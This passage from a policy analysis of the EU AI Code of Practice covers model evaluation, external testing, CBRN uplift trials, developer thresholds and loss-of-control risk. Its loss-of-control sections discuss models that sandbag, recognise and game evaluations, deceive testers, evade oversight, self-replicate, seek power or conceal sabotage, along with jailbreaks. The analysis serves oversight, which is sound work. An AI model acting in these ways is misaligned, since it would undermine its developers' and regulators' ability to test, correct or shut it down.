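The analysis of each risk draws on "model-independent information", which is evidence that can inform the assessment of several models. The signatory can search the web and the scientific literature, study past incidents, compare other models on the market, forecast general trends, and interview experts or members of the public. (Oddly, the Code's list also includes reviews of training data for signs of tampering, which would normally concern one particular model.)

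This information helps the signatory design its model evaluations, which can be sets of questions, practical tasks or simulations. Other methods include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The signatory must also include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions.

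The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", a phrase that recurs throughout the chapter. The glossary in the European Commission's text defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use the same one. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

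Next comes risk modelling, in which the signatory works out the pathways from the model to the harm. The Code does not prescribe a method. For the hospital scenario, Model A's developer could break the pathway into three steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the previous one has happened:

- a capable group attempts such an attack in a given year: 50%
- Model A gives it a working attack that it could not otherwise have built: 10%
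- the attack reaches many hospitals before anyone fixes the flaw: 40%

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

That is a 2% chance per year. All these figures are invented. Real figures would be very uncertain, so the developer might widen the result to a range of 1% to 4%.

The signatory must then estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm. The estimate can be qualitative, quantitative or a mixture. Model A's developer could express it in any of these forms:

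| Form | Invented estimate for the hospital scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Score | "Moderate" |
| Matrix | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Range | 1–4% per year, with damage of EUR 100–500 million |

A probability distribution is also acceptable. The range implies an average annual loss of between EUR 1 million (1% of 100 million) and EUR 20 million (4% of 500 million). This twentyfold gap is not very precise, but it shows the AI Office how unsure the developer is. The word "moderate" could cover the same uncertainty or much more, and nobody could prove it wrong afterwards. The Code accepts both the range and the word. This flexibility is reasonable for harmful manipulation, where a figure in euros might mean very little, but it also lets a signatory choose the vaguest form for the risks it would rather not discuss.

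### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in the full assessment to have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting, and external validity, meaning they are a fair guide to what the model would do elsewhere. The evaluations must also be reproducible, so that other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions.

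For example, suppose Model A completes 30 of 50 hacking exercises. If the solutions were in its training data, the result lacks internal validity. The sample is also small, so the 60% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The Code therefore suggests larger samples and repeated runs under different conditions. External validity is in doubt if the practice networks have no defenders, since real networks usually do. A second team could check reproducibility by repeating the exercises with the same software.

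An international network of government AI institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, has agreed on principles for reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The institutes were still discussing how to extend evaluations from models to whole AI systems. The Code already requires some system-level evaluation, because signatories must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have.

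That requirement is part of the rules on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless. Signatories must minimise this risk and the risk that the model deceives its testers, such as by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). They can give the model more computing time, fine-tune it, or add scaffolding, software that helps a model plan, use tools and try again after a failure. Their elicitation must at least match that of the misuse actors in their scenarios. If the criminals in the hospital scenario could fine-tune Model A or build scaffolding for it, a test in which staff only type questions into a chat window would not be enough.

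The evaluations must also cover the model's safeguards, in more depth the more the final decision relies on them. If Model A's developer considers the cyber risk acceptable only because the model refuses to write attacks, the developer must measure how often the model still refuses when given jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) and after fine-tuning.

The Code also requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. The teams must also have adequate computing power, staff, engineering support and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with few or no safeguards. Without that version, they might measure how well the model refuses requests and learn little about what it can do.

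They also need enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a signatory that allowed one week would need a good explanation. If Model A is to be released on 15 January 2027, and 25 December and 1 January are the only holidays, a 20-business-day evaluation would have to begin by 16 December 2026. The developer should start well before then to leave time to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

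### Two of the specified risks, and the state of the benchmarks

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can increase this risk by enabling less skilled people to carry out such attacks or by making skilled attackers more effective, for example by automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

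Tests for this risk are relatively advanced. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, measures a model's offensive skills, including autonomous attacks, and how easily hidden instructions can hijack it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office was one of three network members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

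The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition could cover a campaign of personalised conversations with millions of voters, but probably not a shopping assistant that pressures customers to buy.

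Testing for manipulation is much less developed. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one AI model tries to persuade another to give it money. The test is cheap, repeatable and harmless, but it is doubtful that the results apply to people, because a model playing the victim may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. The test also covers only a single conversation, while the Code's definition concerns influence on a large scale or on powerful people.

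Signatories have been discussing the problem with the AI Office, which chairs their Signatory Taskforce. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce spent part of its third meeting on identifying manipulation scenarios. This suggests even this early step was still unsettled after the Code was published.

The weakness goes beyond manipulation. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study written for and published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews the available tests. It gives Vanschoren's opinion, not the Commission's, and he wrote it when the Code was in its third draft. He found that benchmarks for general capabilities were fairly mature, while safety benchmarks were at an early stage and covered only some of the risks. One survey he cites lists 144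 safety evaluations, but many test something very specific, and many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considered cybersecurity quite a mature field, and manipulation and loss of control the least developed. Companies had their own safety frameworks but no common standards.

Vanschoren still sees a use for benchmarks. Many models failed more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, which covers 12 hazards, and that is a useful warning. But fixed tests become outdated as models improve, and expert attackers may find ways around them, so he recommends combining benchmarks with red-teaming and updating them about every six months. His analysis supports the Code's insistence on several methods and open-ended testing. It also means that a signatory can follow Appendix 3 carefully and still have only weak evidence about some of the four risks it must always assess.

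His best-known proposal, a "dual trigger", instead addresses which models should count as having systemic risk. He would classify models by their general capabilities and by harmful tendencies found in safety benchmarks. To limit the cost, he suggests a cheap first round of tests for all general-purpose models. Only those that passed a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were intended for high-risk uses would go on to more expensive safety tests.

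The proposal would partly meet Carey's objection that compute does not measure risk. But the study is unclear about whether a model would have to meet both conditions or only one. If both were necessary, the rules would cover fewer models than Article 51 does now. If one were enough, they would cover models whose risks are not specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65). With safety benchmarks as immature as Carey describes, a company could also have good grounds to challenge a classification that depended on them.

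### When outsiders must test the model

For each systemic risk, the Code requires signatories to have outside evaluators test the model in addition to running their own tests, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the search for evaluators fails. A signatory can rely on a failed search only if it began searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

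The exception for failed searches is little help to a company that starts late. If Model A's outside evaluators need 20 business days and the developer finds them through a 20-day call, the call has to open by 18 November 2026. That date leaves no time to choose evaluators and sign contracts after the call closes.

Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security. Like internal teams, they must receive adequate access, information, time and other resources. The signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Without this rule, a company could learn an evaluator's questions and prepare its next model for them. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

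An evaluator's independence is harder to establish than its expertise. The Code excludes evaluators who depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. But it doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer, and a small testing firm with a single large client has an obvious incentive to avoid criticising that client.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the system at a workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. Participants suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The report that accompanies the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, records the office's current views, which may change.

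The same page describes external evaluators as a key element of risk assessment "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the Act. This is a generous reading, because point (b) does not mention outside evaluators and recital 114 allows for internal testing. The wording matters most to companies that have not signed the Code. If the AI Office treats outside testing as part of the binding duty, a non-signatory that relies entirely on its own staff would probably have to justify that choice.

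The office is also considering a more intensive approach called "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators receive employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals on it. This approach could reveal things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as how the company uses its unreleased models. But the office still has basic questions about how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, when a company may delay or redact their findings, and who should grade them.

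It plans to discuss these questions at an online workshop in January 2027, the month of Model A's release. The Code does not currently require embedded evaluation. However, because signatories' tests must be at least state-of-the-art, the AI Office could eventually expect it for some risks without a change to the Code's text.

### The rule for similarly safe models

Developers often release cheaper or slightly altered models that are no more dangerous than ones already on the market. Repeating every test for each of them would be expensive and reveal little. Appendix 2 therefore lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

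The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. The signatory must know enough about the model, and this knowledge is assumed if the signatory developed it. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

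A new model counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different scenario for that risk.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
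3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

For example, Model A's developer later trains a cheaper model. The new model's general scores are slightly lower than Model A's, and it completes 56% of the hacking exercises, compared with Model A's 60%. But it persuades its opponents more often in tests of manipulation. If the new model also meets the other two conditions for cyber offence, the developer can skip external evaluation for that risk. The developer still needs external evaluators for manipulation, unless it cannot find any.

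The rule also exempts the signatory from giving outside evaluators free access for that risk after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the signatory does not have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months. It must still identify the risks, write scenarios and run the benchmarks, because it needs them to make the comparison.

The rule will rarely help with a company's most advanced new model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. It is more useful for the smaller models that follow. The exemption for models released before 10 July 2025 is harder to justify, because it means a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The damage is limited, though, since a new model that scored no higher than one from early 2025 would be far from the frontier.

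The second condition is the weakest part of the rule because it relies on light benchmarks, which are least reliable for the risks where Vanschoren found the tools most immature. If two models both score 98% on an easy test, their scores don't show which is more capable. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, but it lets the signatory decide how wide.

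A reference model can also lose its status, for example if evidence emerges that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference for the newer model or to do the work it skipped. The newer model could remain on the market during that time without any outside test of the risk in question, although the signatory must keep assessing its risks and act if they become unacceptable.

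## Assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

Every signatory must assess the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The European Commission's text of the chapter defines this risk to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The definition covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. A model lowers the barriers if it lets a student carry out an attack that used to require a trained specialist, and it increases the impact if it lets the specialist build a more harmful weapon.

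The word "accidents" covers people who mean no harm. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have given a mosquito-borne virus new properties. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the blocked users as scientists. Research like this can be dangerous even if the applicant does not want a weapon, so a provider that looked only for malicious intent would miss part of the risk.

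### Uplift and its baseline

Most assessments of CBRN risk try to measure uplift, the added success that a person gains from using a model over other sources. A model that only repeats a textbook provides no uplift, because the textbook is already available. Uplift is the central quantity for this risk because assessors cannot tell whether a model lowers a barrier without knowing how high the barrier was before.

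If 2% of attempts at a difficult task succeed without Model A and 3% succeed with it, the uplift is one percentage point, or a factor of 1.5. Either number can be misleading on its own. A large factor may mean little if success remains almost impossible, while one extra success per hundred attempts matters a great deal if each success could kill thousands of people.

The result also depends on what counts as "other sources". If Model A's developer compares it with last year's chatbots, the uplift may be close to zero. Model A's 2028 successor may also show almost no uplift when compared with Model A, even though the steps add up to a large increase over the years. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. The Code does not specify a baseline, so a signatory could choose the one that makes its model look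 least dangerous.

### Question sets and expert red-teaming

Question sets are the least expensive way to test a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's most capable model in September 2026, reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Human experts averaged 0.221. This is good evidence that the model has relevant knowledge, but it does not show whether a novice could ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the advice by hand.

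Small differences between scores mean little. Anthropic recently updated the way it runs this test, and the older Mythos 5 scored higher than another Claude model, Opus 5, on the new version (0.59 against 0.55) but lower on the old one (0.56 against 0.59). Anthropic also plans to retire an automated test of whether models can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and doubts that the scores indicate whether the models' designs would work in reality.

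In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a dangerous scenario and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's experts rate this uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0.

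Red-teaming can uncover weaknesses that multiple-choice tests would miss. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. It readily corrected its plans when someone challenged them, but less expert users tended not to notice the mistakes. However, red-teaming panels are small, and each expert has to imagine how well they would have done without the model.

A related exercise shows the difficulty. Five teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease using an AI model. The graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but the exercise did not test that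 belief because every team had access to it.

### Controlled trials

A controlled trial measures a model's effect by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with 57 novices who worked on biology problems on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

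*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessing the results did not know which group a participant was in.

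The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without classifiers, the separate programs that screen users' requests and the models' answers and normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before random assignment, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques.

The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

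Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

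The trial is the best public evidence on novices in a laboratory, and it is a reason for caution about inferring danger directly from test scores. Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models and found a large effect on computer-based tasks. Much of the difficulty in the laboratory seems to come from the manual skill required. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not prove that the models were safe. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

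The participants also differed from the people a provider has to worry about. They could not work outside the sessions or ask other people for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined group, whose skill the Code expects testers to match, would probably try harder. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

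A provider also cannot apply the figure of 1.4 to later models, which may give better advice and make fewer errors. The results came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If Model A's developer needed as long, it would have had to start in late May 2026 to finish before the release on 15 January 2027, and it would have tested an early version of the model at best. A company can work faster if it doesn't have to write a paper, but large trials will usually lag behind the models they are meant to assess.

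### Developers' thresholds and what follows from them

Developers use this evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold in their own safety policies. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's levels for biology and chemistry, "High" and "Critical", draw a similar line between helping novices with known weapons and helping experts with new ones:

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible |
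| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with catastrophic potential |
| OpenAI High (April 2025) | People with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need |
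| OpenAI Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without human intervention |

Companies have tended to treat the lower threshold as reached when they cannot rule it out. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 after trials in which the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon (*System card*, 2025). OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 and the less powerful Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This caution is sensible because a trial with 153 people could not settle the question.

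CB-2 is more contentious. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, points out that this finding depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests rely on a few specialists, whose judgement outsiders cannot easily check.

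The wording of the threshold has also changed. The older version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies. The new test is whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test seems harder for a model to meet. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2.

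The thresholds determine the safeguards. For models at CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. It releases the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, which blocks many biology requests, and to vetted researchers as Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. The restrictions on biology research go beyond what Anthropic applies at CB-1 alone. The Code gives filtering and limited access for vetted users as examples of suitable safeguards.

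Anthropic believes that these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. Outside evidence on safeguards is older and less reassuring. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards.

### How the thresholds fit the Code

For CBRN, the Code requires a signatory to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 in its safety policy and in its Frontier Compliance Framework, through which it aims to comply with the Code. By Anthropic's own findings, its model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so CB-2 can serve as the required unreached tier. If a later model reached CB-2, Anthropic would have to define a higher tier. OpenAI's High and Critical levels could work in the same way.

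The requirement that a tier be measurable is harder to meet. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, but no score shows that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. The Code does not require a tier to be a single number, so expert ratings on a fixed scale may be enough. A signatory would have a stronger case if it stated in advance which ratings would count as reaching the tier.

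The Mythos 5.1 system card has a section on chemical and biological risks but no separate one on radiological or nuclear risks, which the Code's definition includes. A provider may have good reasons to consider these risks less urgent, such as the difficulty of obtaining the materials, but it still has to assess them. Because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, the Code suggests proxy evaluations in place of tests with classified material.

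In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays an objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic needs to make binding commitments on internal deployment elsewhere, because the Code allows a signatory to use its own model only if the risks are acceptable.

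Outside the largest Western companies, there may be few frameworks to compare with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's rules on thresholds, but names no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### A biology model outside the rules

All these duties apply only to general-purpose models. This condition can exclude specialised models such as ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, while the larger ones are available only through a service with safety filters.

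Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but that the AI Act does not seem to require this. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgements are subjective and rest on the model's documentation. No experiment has measured how much ESM3 would help an attacker, so the paper gives a reason to test the model but does not establish how large the danger is.

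The legal argument is stronger. Article 3(63) doesn't specify whether the "distinct tasks" that make a model general-purpose can all belong to a single science. Recital 98 supports including ESM3 because it suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Recital 99 weighs against including it because its examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

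ESM3 is much less likely to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. Their rule of thumb includes a language criterion, which ESM3 does not meet because it takes in and produces protein data. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems, which nearly describes ESM3.

Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version meets the other part, training compute above 10^23 FLOP, with 1.07 × 10^24. Their other figures contradict this. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual approximation gives:

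6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fifteenth of the threshold. The higher figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and comes to about 4.5 × 10^23 by the same method. The freely available version, the paper's main concern, therefore appears to fail both parts.

Neither failure is conclusive, because the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), which does not require a model to exceed the compute threshold. They point out that Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This shows that the legislators had biology in mind, but it is weak evidence that a protein model is general, because the annex applies only to models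 that are already general-purpose, and a chatbot can process biological sequences too.

The paper is probably right that ESM3 falls outside the Act as the Commission interprets it. The Commission could revise its guidelines without new legislation, but a definition loose enough to include ESM3 might also cover many harmless scientific models. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly would be slower but more precise. A lower compute threshold would be a poor substitute because, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out, a fairly small model trained on biological data can already design new viruses that infect bacteria. No change in the law would retrieve the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

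The Code indirectly covers part of the danger, because the tools that signatories must take into account include other AI models. If a developer's misuse scenarios include an attacker connecting its model to a protein-design model, the developer has to test the combination, even though the provider of the protein-design model may have no such duty.

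## Assessing loss of control

Unlike the other three specified risks, which come from what a model enables people to do, loss of control doesn't require anyone to misuse the model. The European Commission's text of the Code defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes the definition quite broad, because it covers a company that can usually stop its model, but not every time.

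### Where the risk comes from

The definition lists several possible sources of loss of control. Misalignment means that a model acts on something other than what people intended or value. Resistance to goal modification means that its behaviour works against attempts to correct it. Power-seeking means that it acquires more access or resources than its task needs. A model might also copy itself to other computers (self-replication), improve itself, or create and improve other AI models without human direction. The remaining sources are deception and "self-reasoning", a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation.

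The Code classifies self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research as capabilities, and misalignment, power-seeking and harmful resistance to goal modification as propensities. Deception counts as both, since a model may be able to mislead people without tending to do so.

If Model A cannot copy itself to another computer even when testers instruct it to and help it, its developer does not need to know whether it would try. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to rely on evidence about its tendencies, and even a clean test record leaves room for many failures in use. If Model A shows no harmful resistance in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests). At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves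 in tests as it does elsewhere.

How much harm a failure could do also depends on affordances, such as the model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight.

### Why misuse is easier to assess

Assessors have little history to study for loss of control, whereas for misuse they can draw on past crimes and accidents. The 2026 incidents with AI agents have begun to provide real cases, but too few to estimate a useful rate. Uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, are useful for assessing misuse but don't help much here, because the danger does not depend on how much a user gains from the model.

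In the hospital scenario, Model A's developer could check its estimate of attempted attacks against police records. It has no similar records for estimating the chance that a coding agent starts working against its operators. The Code's precautionary principle offers limited help because it guides the identification of risks, and every signatory's list of risks already includes loss of control.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This can distort any evaluation, but it is particularly damaging when the evaluation is meant to show how the model behaves unobserved. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the capabilities that can create risk. Its definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including underperformance in a test that the model has detected. Because the definition concerns behaviour, a signatory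 does not have to decide whether a model has intentions.

To limit deception during tests, the Code suggests measuring or reducing a model's ability to evade oversight, and using readable reasoning traces that reflect how the model reaches its answers. Where appropriate, evaluators should also have access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way).

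In the Model Report, a signatory must also describe the limits of its safety measures. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. This is a serious problem for loss of control because the training may remove the visible signs of bad behaviour without making the model safer.

The Code's list of evaluation methods also includes "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait to study it under controlled conditions. They partly make up for the lack of real cases, but a trait that researchers have built in may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

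### What public benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well widely used benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five common ones and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks have 194,955 questions in total, 59% of them from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge.

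Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, noting which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each tested. The researchers compared three AI models against these labels and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the questions concerned familiar problems. On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. (The categories overlap, because one question can count towards several.) Only 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, concerned the components that the researchers assigned to loss of control:

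| Component | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The 0.4% figure overstates the share of questions that test for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues found that the misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories and come from philosophy exams in MMLU. A model can answer these questions correctly and still ignore its instructions. Without them, 31 questions remain, about 0.016% of the collection.

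The comparison between risks is less reliable. The paper reaches 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation by counting questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The researchers also left that ability out of their loss-of-control group, although the Code's definition of loss of control mentions deception. Including it would raise loss-of-control coverage to at most 0.8%. The researchers had to make these choices themselves because the Code does not link the capabilities and propensities it lists to particular risks.

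The choice of benchmarks partly explains the zeros. None of the six was designed to test for loss of control, and the study excluded coding benchmarks. It also did not cover developers' own tests or the confidential evaluations that outside groups such as METR and Apollo run for them. The study's list of capabilities and propensities differs slightly from the one in the final Code, which has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities.

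The results show that a signatory could not satisfy the Code with high scores on these benchmarks, and that outsiders cannot use those scores to compare how controllable two companies' models are. It does not follow that developers fail to test for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring during use, and that researchers build interactive tests for autonomous behaviour.

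### What developers and institutes test for

In their own assessments, developers pay particular attention to whether a model can automate AI research. The concern is that a model that can design and train its successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or check the results. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary last revised in May 2026, collects the companies' thresholds. Anthropic's threshold in its 2025 safety policy was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's most demanding threshold was a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. OpenAI also tests whether its models can accelerate AI research.

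In a 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the entry-level job. That finding is now dated because the company has since released stronger models. The Opus 4.5 system card had already acknowledged that models with very effective scaffolding might not be far from the threshold.

Other work from 2026 examines models' propensities and the tests themselves. Anthropic researchers reported that an audit before release can catch an "overt saboteur", but a model that concealed its sabotage would be the harder and more important case. A team led by Tim Tian Hua trained a model to recognise evaluations, to test a technique for making such models behave as they would in real use. Techniques like these may help signatories meet the Code's requirement to minimise deception, but success on a model organism does not prove that a method would work on a commercial model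 whose faults are unknown.

### Models that act on their own

AI agents make loss of control a more practical problem because they take long series of actions with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. An agent can adapt its behaviour over time, and its actions may depend on one company's model, another's software and a third's instructions.

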